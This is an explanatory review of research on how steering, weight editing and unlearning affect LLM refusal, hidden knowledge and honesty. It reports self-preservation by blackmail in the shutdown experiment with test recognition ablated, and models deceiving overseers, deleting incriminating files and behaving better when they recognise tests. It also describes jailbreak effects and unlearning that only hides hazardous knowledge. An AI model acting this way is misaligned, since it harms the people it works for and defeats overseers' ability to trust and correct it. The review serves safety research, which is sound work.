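Testing refusal on plainly worded harmful requests is not always enough either. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied steering to reduce *over-refusal*, a model's tendency to decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Every method in the main comparison had a safeguard for refusal. Four learned from examples of the model refusing harmful requests, and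 the fifth had a geometric constraint.

Steering with the simplest method, a difference of means, raised Llama-8B-Instruct's compliance with harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from 84% to 92%. It also lowered the model's safety score on plain harmful requests from 0.97 to 0.93, where 1 means no harmful content. When Goyal and Daumé put *jailbreak prompts*, text written to get around refusal, in front of the same harmful requests, steering lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.27.

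The other combinations of model and method followed the same pattern. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the safety score fell by about 0.01 on plain requests and 0.16 on jailbreak prompts. Some scores rose on plain requests and others fell, but all 20 fell on jailbreak prompts, by 0.05 to 0.30. General knowledge and mathematics scores changed by less than 0.1, except when one method seriously damaged one model.

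A simple model of refusal, which Xiong and colleagues also use, can explain why the loss stays hidden. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score w·h exceeds a threshold, where w is some fixed vector. Steering changes the score to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses any request scoring above 0. A plain harmful request scores 5, and the same request with a jailbreak prompt scores 1.5. A steering vector that lowers every score by 2 leaves the plain request at 3, so the model still refuses it. The jailbreak version drops to −0.5, and the model complies. Steering reduces the safety margin equally in both cases, but a test that checks only whether the model refuses plain requests would miss it.

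Results from other models fit this account. When Li and colleagues steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy, the share of harmful answers to plain requests typically changed by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak prompts, it rose by up to 57 points for some traits and fell by up to 50 for others.

The side effects also extend beyond refusal. Siu and colleagues measured them on 17 datasets in seven areas, including bias, hallucination and moral judgment. They steered a model in one area and compared its scores in the others before and after:

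entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)²].

Here y_d and y′_d are the scores on dataset d without and with steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the steered area. Because the differences are squared, improvements count as much as losses. Averaging can also make a serious loss on one dataset look modest. If the score on one of 16 datasets fell by 40 points and the rest did not change, the entanglement would be √(1600/16) = 10 points.

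The individual results are therefore more informative than the total. Steering Llama-3.1-8B toward fewer contradictions of its source material left it partly jailbroken, far more explicitly biased and less moral in its judgments. This happened even with *conditional steering*, which is supposed to limit side effects by adding the vector only when the input meets some condition. The study's largest loss, 76%, was in social behavior.

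Side effects in one model poorly predicted those in another. Steering against the same kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Steering models to answer harmful requests severely affected Llama-3.1-8B's scores on explicit bias and commonsense morality but had a negligible effect on Qwen-2.5-7B's.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the loss?

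A steering vector may weaken refusal simply because part of it points against the refusal direction. Li and colleagues measured this overlap with the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For each steering vector they also measured how the success rate of a simple jailbreak prompt changed between strengths −1.5 and 1.5. They then fitted a straight line for each model:

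change in success rate per unit of strength = a + b cos(v, r).

In Qwen 32B, b was −193, so a vector with a cosine of −0.1 raised the success rate by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to r. The cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. The strong correlations come from few data points, since the correlation and p-value for Qwen 3B imply that the line was fitted to about nine vectors. They also come from the jailbreak prompt that showed the clearest effect.

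A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction r predicted effects that the name of its trait did not. Steering toward coordination with other AI systems made models more resistant to jailbreak prompts, while steering toward self-awareness made them less resistant. Overlap also predicted how often models refused harmless requests. The self-awareness vector, which points against r, reduced these false refusals, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points along r, sharply increased them.

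To test whether the overlap causes the damage, Li and colleagues removed it by ablating r from each steering vector. This reduced the average effect on refusal by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, which suggests that the overlap is not the whole cause. In Qwen 14B with one of the jailbreak prompts, steering changed the success rate by an average of 20.6 points with the original vectors and 17.4 points with the ablated ones.

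The cosine can predict the effect well even though removing the overlap achieves little, because the two results measure different things. The fitted line uses the difference between the two ends of the strength range, so a vector that did equal damage at −1.5 and 1.5 would count as having no effect. The removal test averages the absolute change over all strengths, so it includes such damage.

The refusal direction may also be only one of several that matter. Suppose five directions at right angles contribute equally to refusal, and a steering vector opposes all five equally. If other vectors behave similarly, the cosine with any one direction would predict the damage very well. But removing that direction from the vector would reduce the damage by only 20%, which is within the range that Li and colleagues found. They give this explanation and also suggest that later layers may rebuild a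 component along r after its removal from the vector.

The fifth method in Goyal and Daumé's comparison finds a direction for false refusal, makes it orthogonal to the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and ablates what remains. This should leave the main refusal direction alone. On plain harmful requests, the safety score changed by no more than 0.05 in any model, but on jailbreak prompts it still fell by 0.09 to 0.25.

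*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (August 2026) supports a broader version of the overlap explanation. It used optimization to find the harmful part of a steering vector, rather than assuming that this part lay along r. The search had to keep the steering working and false refusals within a limit, and it produced a single direction to remove. Removing that direction from the steering vector greatly reduced the loss of safety, even against types of attack that the search had not included, and had little effect on the intended steering.

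Refusal can still have several directions even if removing a single direction from the steering vector removes all the damage. In the example with five, the harmful part of the steering vector is the sum of its five components, and that sum is itself a single direction. A search can find such a direction even when the difference between harmful and harmless prompts doesn't point to it.

### Random vectors barely overlap with any fixed direction

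The effect of random vectors on refusal is harder to explain by overlap with r. The residual stream of Llama3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/4,096. If we choose r as one of the axes, the coordinate along it is the vector's cosine with r, which is typically √(1/4,096) = 1/64, or about 0.016. Only about one random vector in 700 has a cosine above 0.05 or below −0.05. Yet 387 of the 1,000 random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues tried on this model broke refusal on at least five prompts.

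A random vector typically overlaps only slightly with the refusal directions, even if there are several of them. For k directions at right angles to each other, the typical overlap with the whole set is √(k/4,096). Even 41 directions, or 1% of the 4,096 dimensions, would give an overlap of only 0.1.

The 30 most harmful SAE features also aligned little with the refusal direction r, with a mean cosine of 0.027. The cosines of the top seven ranged from −0.022 to 0.024, so some pointed slightly along r and others slightly against it. If these features worked by opposing r, their cosines should at least all have the same sign.

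Cosine does not depend on length, however, and these vectors were long. In Llama3.1-8B, Korznikov and colleagues made them 0.75 times as long as the average activation. At that length, a vector whose cosine with r is 1/64 moves the activation along r by about 1.2% of the average activation's length. A shift this small could matter only for a prompt that the model was already close to answering.

A long vector can also weaken refusal without pointing against it, because of the rescaling before each sublayer. Suppose the activation has length 1 and the added vector has length 0.75 and is at right angles to it. The sum has length √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25. After rescaling, every original component of the activation, including the one along r, is 20% smaller than it would be without the added vector. This is a calculation, not an experimental finding, and it can't explain everything, because rescaling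 would weaken refusal about equally for every random vector, whereas in the experiment different vectors broke refusal on different prompts.

Korznikov and colleagues infer that random steering disrupts the process by which the model comes to refuse, instead of canceling a finished refusal signal, because it weakened refusal most at early and middle layers and much less at late ones. They may be right, but a vector added late also passes through fewer layers, so it has less opportunity to disrupt anything.

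The damage looks one-sided partly because their unsteered models refused every harmful request, so steering could only reduce refusal. When Li and colleagues used jailbreak prompts that sometimes worked even without steering, some vectors made the models safer. A fuller test of general fragility would also count how often random vectors make a model refuse harmless requests.

### How a small disturbance can change the whole answer

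The first tokens of an answer influence everything the model writes after them. Xiong and colleagues split the probability of an answer y to a prompt x into two factors:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens).

This explanation builds on an earlier hypothesis that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. If a model begins with "I can't", it will probably go on to refuse. If steering makes that opening less likely, the model may start to comply and then continue. This would explain how a request for JSON can interfere with refusal, since the answer has to start with a bracket instead of an apology.

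To test this, the researchers took 125 harmful answers that another model had written and fed them to the original and steered models. At each token they compared the two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(token) log [p(token)/q(token)],

which is 0 when the distributions p and q are identical. The divergence was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly leveled off. So steering changed the predictions most where a refusal would normally begin. The measurement doesn't establish that this early change causes the harmful answers. Researchers could test that by switching steering on only after the first few tokens and checking whether refusal survives.

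Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes harmful prompts look harmless to the model. They plotted activations from a late layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two dimensions and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. They describe the plot as qualitative. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts across the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. But according to the Mistral judge, compliance steering cut this model's refusals by 56 points and JSON steering by only 3. So which side of the line a prompt falls on seems to have little to do with whether the model refuses it.

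Steering toward a harmless goal probably weakens refusal both because the vector overlaps with the refusal direction and because refusal is generally fragile. How much each contributes depends on the vector. Vectors computed from examples of a behavior often have a substantial component along or against the refusal direction, and its sign predicts whether refusal becomes stronger or weaker. Random vectors and many SAE features have almost no such component but still weaken refusal. A strongly negative cosine with the refusal direction is therefore a good reason to reject a steering vector, but a cosine near zero is not evidence that the vector is safe. Null-space constraints confine an intervention to directions that leave chosen activations or outputs unchanged, so they too can protect only what their designers thought to measure.

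### Safety at one dose does not imply safety at another

Most of these explanations assume that the effect of steering is proportional to its strength. They rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. In a common version, a longer vector means more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors represents both concepts. If refusal followed these rules, a steering vector v applied at strength α would change the refusal score by α(w·v), so measuring the effect at one or two strengths would be enough to predict it at others.

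*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives counterexamples to both rules. In the first experiment, Hewitt applied a single vector to a language model at four strengths. Each strength steered the model toward a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not toward the other three. In the second, two vectors each steered the model toward a different task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task.

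Because Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, the experiments show that a model can respond very differently to the same direction at different strengths, but not how often this happens with vectors made for ordinary purposes. Hewitt responds to the objection that trained vectors are unnatural and that differences of means or SAE features would behave better. Nobody has defined what makes a vector natural, Hewitt argues, and trained vectors steer more effectively with less harm to the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that some directions may work linearly, but advises relying on strong evaluations of what an intervention does rather than on intuitions about directions.

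Even without such unusual vectors, stronger steering can make a model look safer than it does at lower strengths. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Falcon3-7B with random vectors on a single harmful prompt, compliance peaked at 3% at a moderate strength. It fell at higher strengths because the answers turned into nonsense, which counted as safe. Someone who tested only a high strength, assuming that lower ones must be safer, would have missed the peak.

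A team that changes the strength of a steering vector should therefore test refusal again, even if it lowered the strength. It should also retest when it combines two vectors that passed separately. Each test needs enough prompts, because a model that complies with 4.6% of harmful requests would still refuse all 20 harmful prompts in a test about 39% of the time.

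## What else changes when a fact or behavior is edited into the weights?

A weight edit and its side effects stay in the stored model, unlike steering, which stops when someone switches it off. The best-studied edits replace a single fact and alter only a small part of the model. But that part also processes unrelated inputs, which in a chat model include harmful requests and questions about the model itself.

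### Writing one fact into a matrix

Suppose a team wants to use ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to update a model after Norvane, an invented company, moves its headquarters from Boston to Denver. The prompt is "Norvane has its headquarters in".

The team first needs to choose a layer to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, used *causal tracing*. In this method, researchers add noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore internal states from the undisturbed run, a few at a time, to see which ones recover it. Edits worked best at the location the tracing identified, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. If the model splits the name into "Nor" and "vane", that token is "vane".

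Teams can also skip the tracing and use a default layer, such as layer 6 in GPT-J. *CounterMoral* (2026) did this when it used ROME to edit moral judgments instead of facts. An edit that works at some layer doesn't prove that the model stored the fact there, since *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between causal tracing results and editing results.

ROME treats one matrix in the chosen layer, the output matrix W of the MLP, as a store of associations. The input to W at "vane" is the *key*, k\*, and the output Wk\* is the *value*. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME uses gradient descent to find a new value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Denver" when it replaces the old one. It then changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

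W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Here C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys k that ordinary text produces, so it records which input directions the matrix normally receives. The added term has rank one, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify edited layers.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what C does. Suppose W turns the key k\* = (1, 1) into (2, 1), and "Denver" requires the value (2, 3.5). Let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, meaning that ordinary keys are larger along the first coordinate. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), and for any key (k₁, k₂) the edit adds

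(0, 2) × (0.25k₁ + k₂)

to the output. For k\* this is (0, 2.5), exactly the change required. But the edit also changes the output by 0.5 for the key (1, 0) and by 2 for the key (0, 1), even though neither has anything to do with Norvane. If the method ignored C, both outputs would change by 1.25.

The correction therefore protects inputs that resemble the text used to estimate C, at the expense of others. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used 100,000 samples from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These articles contain few requests for help with a crime or questions to a model about itself. If those inputs produce keys in directions that Wikipedia text seldom uses, an edit could disturb them more than it disturbs ordinary facts. This is inferred from the formula and is not an experimental finding. The same reasoning would apply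 to AlphaEdit, a later method that tries to leave the outputs for sampled keys entirely unchanged.

### Many facts and many edits

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. For each fact, it finds a change δ to the residual stream at the last of these layers, L, that would make the model give the new answer. Then, starting from the lowest layer, it edits the MLP at each layer l to supply a fraction 1/(L − l + 1) of the part of δ still missing at layer L.

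*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that MEMIT collects the keys and activations again at each layer because every edit changes the inputs to higher layers. In GPT-J, the edited layers are 3 to 8. If the change for Norvane has length 6, layer 3 should supply 6/6 = 1 and layer 4 should supply 5/5 = 1. But if only half of layer 3's contribution reaches layer 8, 5.5 is still missing and layer 4 has to supply 5.5/5 = 1.1.

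*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) writes the update for one layer as

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of M are the values they should produce. The method multiplies C by a constant, which was 15,000 for GPT-J. A larger constant protects existing associations better but stores the new ones less exactly.

An edit can change an activation by a large amount. The settings for GPT-J allow the change, δ, to be up to 0.75 times as long as the activation itself. Korznikov and colleagues weakened refusal with random steering vectors of about the same relative length. But an edit is more selective than steering, because it has its full effect only on inputs with a matching key.

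Teams that keep a model up to date will edit it repeatedly. Each edit to the same matrix adds another term uᵢvᵢᵀ, so after n edits the output for any key k has changed by

Σ uᵢ(vᵢ·k), summed over i = 1 to n.

Suppose each edit shifts the output for some unrelated input by 1% of the output's length. If the shifts point in independent directions, they partly cancel and add up to about √n percent after n edits, or 10% after 100. If they all point the same way, 100 edits shift the output by its entire length. The unrelated input could also be about a fact edited earlier, such as Norvane's new headquarters.

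*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that a model edited repeatedly forgets gradually at first and then catastrophically. Each new edit relies on activations that earlier edits have distorted, and this feedback may contribute to the sudden collapse. Youssef and colleagues note that edits can harm a model's general capabilities under certain conditions, but that other researchers have fixed such problems with minor changes to the methods.

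A team could easily miss the gradual phase if it compared each version only with the one before. If each of 40 edits lowered the refusal rate by half a percentage point, no single comparison would look alarming, but comparing the final version with the original model would show a loss of 20 points.

### What the standard scores measure

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores. *Efficacy*, or success, measures whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. *Generalization* measures whether it still gives that answer when the prompt is reworded. *Specificity*, or locality, measures whether answers about other subjects stay the same. On one set of factual questions, the editing method ROME scored 99.8% for efficacy and 88.1% for generalization in GPT2-XL, according to Youssef and colleagues.

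The specificity score can reveal serious damage. In the ROME paper, ordinary fine-tuning inserted facts into GPT-J with 100% efficacy, but the model then answered nearly 90% of questions about neighboring subjects incorrectly. For Norvane, a neighboring question might concern another company that really is based in Boston.

But these are all questions about facts. A model could answer them all correctly and still have become more willing to help with a crime, or worse at noticing an injected concept. The ROME paper's main results also couldn't show damage to trained refusal, because they are for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, base models that weren't trained to refuse harmful requests.

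### Refusal, truthfulness and reporting after an edit

Banerjee's doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2025), compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B before and after editing with ROME. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4 judged to raise ethical concerns.

| Set of harmful requests | Original model | Edited model |
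|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 24.5% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6% | 43.6% |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.9% |
| HarmEval | 12.7% | 18.2% |

The edited model did no worse on the first three sets, and on HEx-PHI its rate of harmful answers fell by half. The clearest increase was on NicheHazardQA, which covers subjects such as hate speech, propaganda and conspiracy theories. The increase on TechHazardQA was small enough to be noise. The result for HarmEval is doubtful because another table in the thesis lists the original model's rate as 21.6%, which would turn the increase into a decrease.

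The average rate of harmful answers across the six sets fell from 28.1% to 25.5%, even though the rate on NicheHazardQA rose by 12 points. A team that looked only at the average would conclude that editing had made the model slightly safer and would miss that increase.

These figures are weak evidence about benign edits, because the description of the experimental setup does not specify what the edits inserted, and in a separate experiment in the same chapter, Banerjee deliberately inserted unethical answers. In that separate experiment, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, gave almost no indication of which model was more dangerous. The original model scored 45.2%. Of the edited models, the one that gave the most harmful answers in pseudocode scored 44.7%, and the one that gave the fewest scored 44.9%.

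Banerjee also tested these models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model favors true statements over common misconceptions. Accuracy on one version fell from 29.9% before editing to 29.2% and 27.3% afterward. TruthfulQA is related to honesty, but a model can score well on it and still misreport its own conduct.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is a particular concern for the edited fact. MEMIT optimizes the edit to make the new answer as probable as possible, within limits on the size of the change and its side effects. If the edited model is very confident that Norvane is in Denver, that confidence comes from the optimization and would be just as high if the team had entered the wrong city. The team would need separate measurements to find out whether the edit also distorts the model's confidence about other subjects.

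Neither the concept-injection experiments nor the standard editing scores show whether a model can still report on itself after a weight edit, because the experiments changed activations and the scores measure knowledge of facts. Any test of self-reporting after an edit should also measure refusal, since Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that just training Qwen 2.5 32B to detect steering weakened its refusal.

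Running concept injection before and after a benign edit could fill the gap. The test would also need a control edit, a random rank-one change that shifts the model's predictions as much as the benign edit does. Comparing the two would help separate the effect of the inserted fact from the effect of changing the weight matrix at all.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Developers also change weights to make a model forget something, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. They call this *unlearning* and usually check it by asking the model questions about the subject. A low score could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still has it but doesn't use it when answering.

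Making a model forget even one fact is harder than changing its answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, it took between 44 and 273, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. One neuron can also contribute to unrelated facts. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so removing it to suppress hacking knowledge could also affect answers about the Bible.

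In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

The usual test asks a model to pick answer A, B, C or D. Some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

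凤凰网 describes two ways in which the methods hid answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In other models, including those trained with gradient ascent, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the output. These methods had increased the activity of neurons that respond to all kinds of text, usually to between 3 and 50 times its earlier level and in one case to hundreds of times. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

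For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations. The correct answer then ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. Before that step, the probability test alone could have suggested that most of the knowledge was gone, so the count of 14 models may understate how many retained knowledge they appeared to have lost.

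Other research supports the conclusion. *Erase or Hide?* found that widely used unlearning methods create neurons that suppress knowledge without erasing it. In an earlier study, summarized in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, researchers divided the unlearned facts into two groups, chosen so that learning the first would not help a model guess the second. They retrained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the facts in the second group must have survived in the weights.

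### What an overseer can conclude from silence

An overseer who assumes that knowledge has been removed because the model no longer states it may give people more access to the model than is safe. Anyone who can change the weights could restore the knowledge, and sometimes asking different questions is enough to recover it. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study that used reworded questions and strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). Hiding knowledge can still stop casual misuse, but it gives much weaker protection than removing it.

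The knowledge could also return by accident. If one direction in the activations suppresses it, a later, unrelated intervention might cancel part of that direction. A team that steers or edits an unlearned model should therefore repeat the tests for hazardous knowledge as well as those for refusal.

Hidden knowledge also makes the model's reports less reliable. A model that says it knows nothing about a type of attack may be mistaken without intending to deceive. Unlearning trains the model to give different answers, but doesn't ensure that its reports of what it knows stay accurate.

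Shone and Dunlap's experiments on other fine-tuned models illustrate that a model's outputs can fail to reveal what fine-tuning changed. They had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 58 models with hidden behaviors, such as hinting at a secret word without ever saying it. The auditor was right in 40% of its audits when it had access only to the models' outputs, in 61% when it could also steer the models along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and in 75% when it had information about individual neurons as well.

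To establish that knowledge is gone, overseers need to try to bring it back, for example by retraining the model on related facts or undoing the largest shifts in its activations. Even if an attempt fails, it is limited evidence that the knowledge is gone, because another method might succeed.

Better methods may make removal more likely. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) identifies representations that many subjects share and excludes them from the update, so that unlearning targets only what is specific to the unwanted facts. Anthropic has tried a different method, GRAM, which directs knowledge of subjects such as virology into separate modules during training. Deleting a module removed the capability about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to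 restore by retraining. General performance did not fall. With GRAM, developers must decide before training what they may want to remove.

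## What happens when overseers change what a model notices or admits?

Most of the damage described so far was a side effect of steering or editing for some other purpose. Auditors also deliberately suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, or steer it toward honesty, and treat what it then does or says as evidence. This evidence is only good if the intervention didn't produce the behavior itself.

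### Why auditors suppress the recognition of a test

A safety test is informative if the model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use. A model with *evaluation awareness* recognizes that it is being tested, whether or not it says so, and may behave better as a result. According to the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by Willison, Anthropic withheld full results from three families of staged scenarios because the model had often said it recognized them as tests. Anthropic expected that it also recognized them when it didn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for a similar reason.

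Counting how often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of how often it recognizes one. In six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a direction that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet a judge model detected no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers to test prompts. From one prompt to the next, the internal signal predicted what the models wrote little or no better than a random direction did. Steering toward the test side of the direction made three of the models mention tests more. An auditor who removes those mentions can't assume that the model has stopped recognizing tests.

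### The blackmail experiment

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. The J-lens, which lists words a model is poised to say, showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

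The researchers chose 28 tokens that indicated the model had recognized the scenario as artificial, such as "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation". They ablated the matching directions at every token position throughout the J-space layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

| Measure | Intact model | Test-related directions ablated |
|---|---|---|
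| Runs in which the model said it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

If the ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance that all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated group is about 1 in 10,000. Runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

The intact model typically began its reasoning by calling the situation a test of its ethics, then declined to use blackmail. The ablated model treated the shutdown as real, and in a minority of runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option. In the large majority it still declined, reasoning that blackmail is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognizing the test was only one cause of the good behavior, and that the ablation brought out a tendency that otherwise stayed hidden.

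### A hidden disposition or damaged judgment?

On that reading, the intact model would sometimes attempt blackmail if it believed the situation was real. The lens gives this some support, since "leverage" and "threatening" appeared before the model had written anything, although a model also has to represent blackmail to reject it.

The ablation may instead have damaged the model's judgment. The direction for "fake" isn't specific to tests. In audits of another model, Opus 4.6, the lens showed "fake" as the model decided to present an invented software bug as real, and "fake" and "fraud" when it passed off its own subagent's approval as a human's. If Sonnet 4.5 uses the same direction to recognize its own dishonesty, ablating it could remove a reason to stop. The drop from 71% to 3% may also overstate how much recognition the model lost, because ablating a word's vector can suppress only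 the word, as Nanda warned.

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic raises a third possibility, that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how a model recognizes misuse. A deployed model would still make that check, but the ablated model has lost much of its ability to do so. The 7% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would attempt blackmail in a real company.

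The main text of the paper compares the ablated model only with the intact one. Four further controls would help separate the readings:

- **Unrelated directions.** Ablate 28 other J-lens directions that change the model's predictions about as much. If blackmail rises equally, the general disturbance explains it.
- **Decisions without suspicion.** Apply the original ablation to moral decisions in which the intact model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If its choices get worse there, the ablation has damaged something besides test recognition.
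- **A more convincing scenario.** Rewrite the scenario until the intact model no longer represents it as fake. Blackmail at a similar rate would be the best evidence of a hidden disposition, because nobody would have altered the model.
- **Models with known behavior.** Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, describes training models to act differently in evaluations, so the researchers know what suppression ought to reveal. A matching set trained to behave well in both settings would be just as useful. If suppression made those models misbehave, it would have created the behavior.

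### The same technique in system cards

Anthropic had already used a related method in its 2025 system card for Sonnet 4.5, and repeated it on later models. Auditors subtracted test-related vectors instead of ablating them. Some vectors were SAE features, and others came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one. The cards also report results for control vectors.

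| Model | Effect of suppressing test recognition | Effect of control vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Misconduct rose from 0% to at most 8–9% on 100 staged prompts | No misconduct |
| Opus 4.5 | Modest rise in automated audits, slight rise in blackmail | Similar but weaker rise in audits, none in blackmail |
| Opus 4.6 | Moderate rise in audits with one of four vectors, near zero in staged scenarios | Much smaller effect in audits |
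| Mythos Preview, early version | Moderate rise in audits, mostly in help with misuse | Smaller or not significant |

The Sonnet 4.5 result is the strongest evidence that the content of the vectors matters, because ten random SAE features produced no misconduct. But Anthropic matched the random features in length only to the other SAE features, not to the prompt-pair vectors, whose lengths varied. One prompt-pair vector led the model to delete incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Sonnet 4.5 usually reasons aloud before such an act, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have degraded its reasoning.

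The effect also depended on the scenario. In a test of research sabotage, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the evaluation on all 50 prompts, but suppression raised misconduct to only a few percent. In a test involving financial crimes, misconduct stayed at zero. If good behavior depended mainly on spotting the test, suppression should have raised misconduct much more on the sabotage prompts.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic attributes some of the rise in the audits to steering itself, since random features had a similar effect. As a side effect, some vectors made the model less likely to tell users that its instructions encouraged it to deceive them, and less firm with users who believed impossible things. Other vectors improved its behavior, and random ones sometimes changed the scores as much. Suppression didn't change scores on biology questions, so the auditors found no sign that the model had been hiding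 knowledge of biology.

The controls for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came from neutral sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. In both models, the largest or near-largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. General damage to refusal would also increase this cooperation, and Korznikov and colleagues found that even random vectors can weaken refusal. The controls had a smaller effect, which suggests that general damage isn't the whole explanation. It would help to measure refusal of plainly harmful requests under the same steering, without a staged scenario.

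Anthropic set the strength for Mythos Preview near the highest level at which strange outputs stayed negligible, as it had for the two Opus models. This keeps the text readable but doesn't show that the model's judgment is intact.

Suppression may also be incomplete. On the blackmail test, Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's answers and used an *activation oracle*, a tool that describes activations in words, to check whether the model recognized the test without saying so. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common. This measure can overcount, because a single description that mentioned a test was enough to count the whole transcript as aware. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 1% of tokens, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 40% of transcripts in which the model did not recognize the test.

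longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that suppressing the model's internal recognition of tests increased deception more than in earlier models, even though fewer than 1% of its transcripts in the standard audit mentioned evaluation. Anthropic said the finding needed further work and that it had not fully resolved the matter before release.

### Steering toward honesty

Overseers can also try to make a model admit what it would otherwise conceal. In 2026, researchers tested this on Llama-3.3-70B. They had the model respond to 50 scenarios under two system prompts, one honest and one malicious, and averaged its activations over each response. They trained a linear classifier to separate the averages produced under the honest prompt from those produced under the malicious one. The classifier gives a unit vector r and a boundary m. A token with activation h counts as dishonest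 if its projection z = r·h is below m.

The simplest method adds the same vector to every token. Two selective methods change only tokens below the boundary. The first moves them to a fixed target t on the honest side, and the second reflects them across the boundary:

target: h becomes h + (t − z)r

mirror: h becomes h + 2(m − z)r

Suppose m = 0 and t = 3. If a token is at −0.1, barely on the dishonest side, the target method moves it to 3, while the mirror method moves it only to 0.1. In Llama, activations from ordinary tasks lay near or below the boundary, so the target method made large changes to text that had nothing to do with lying.

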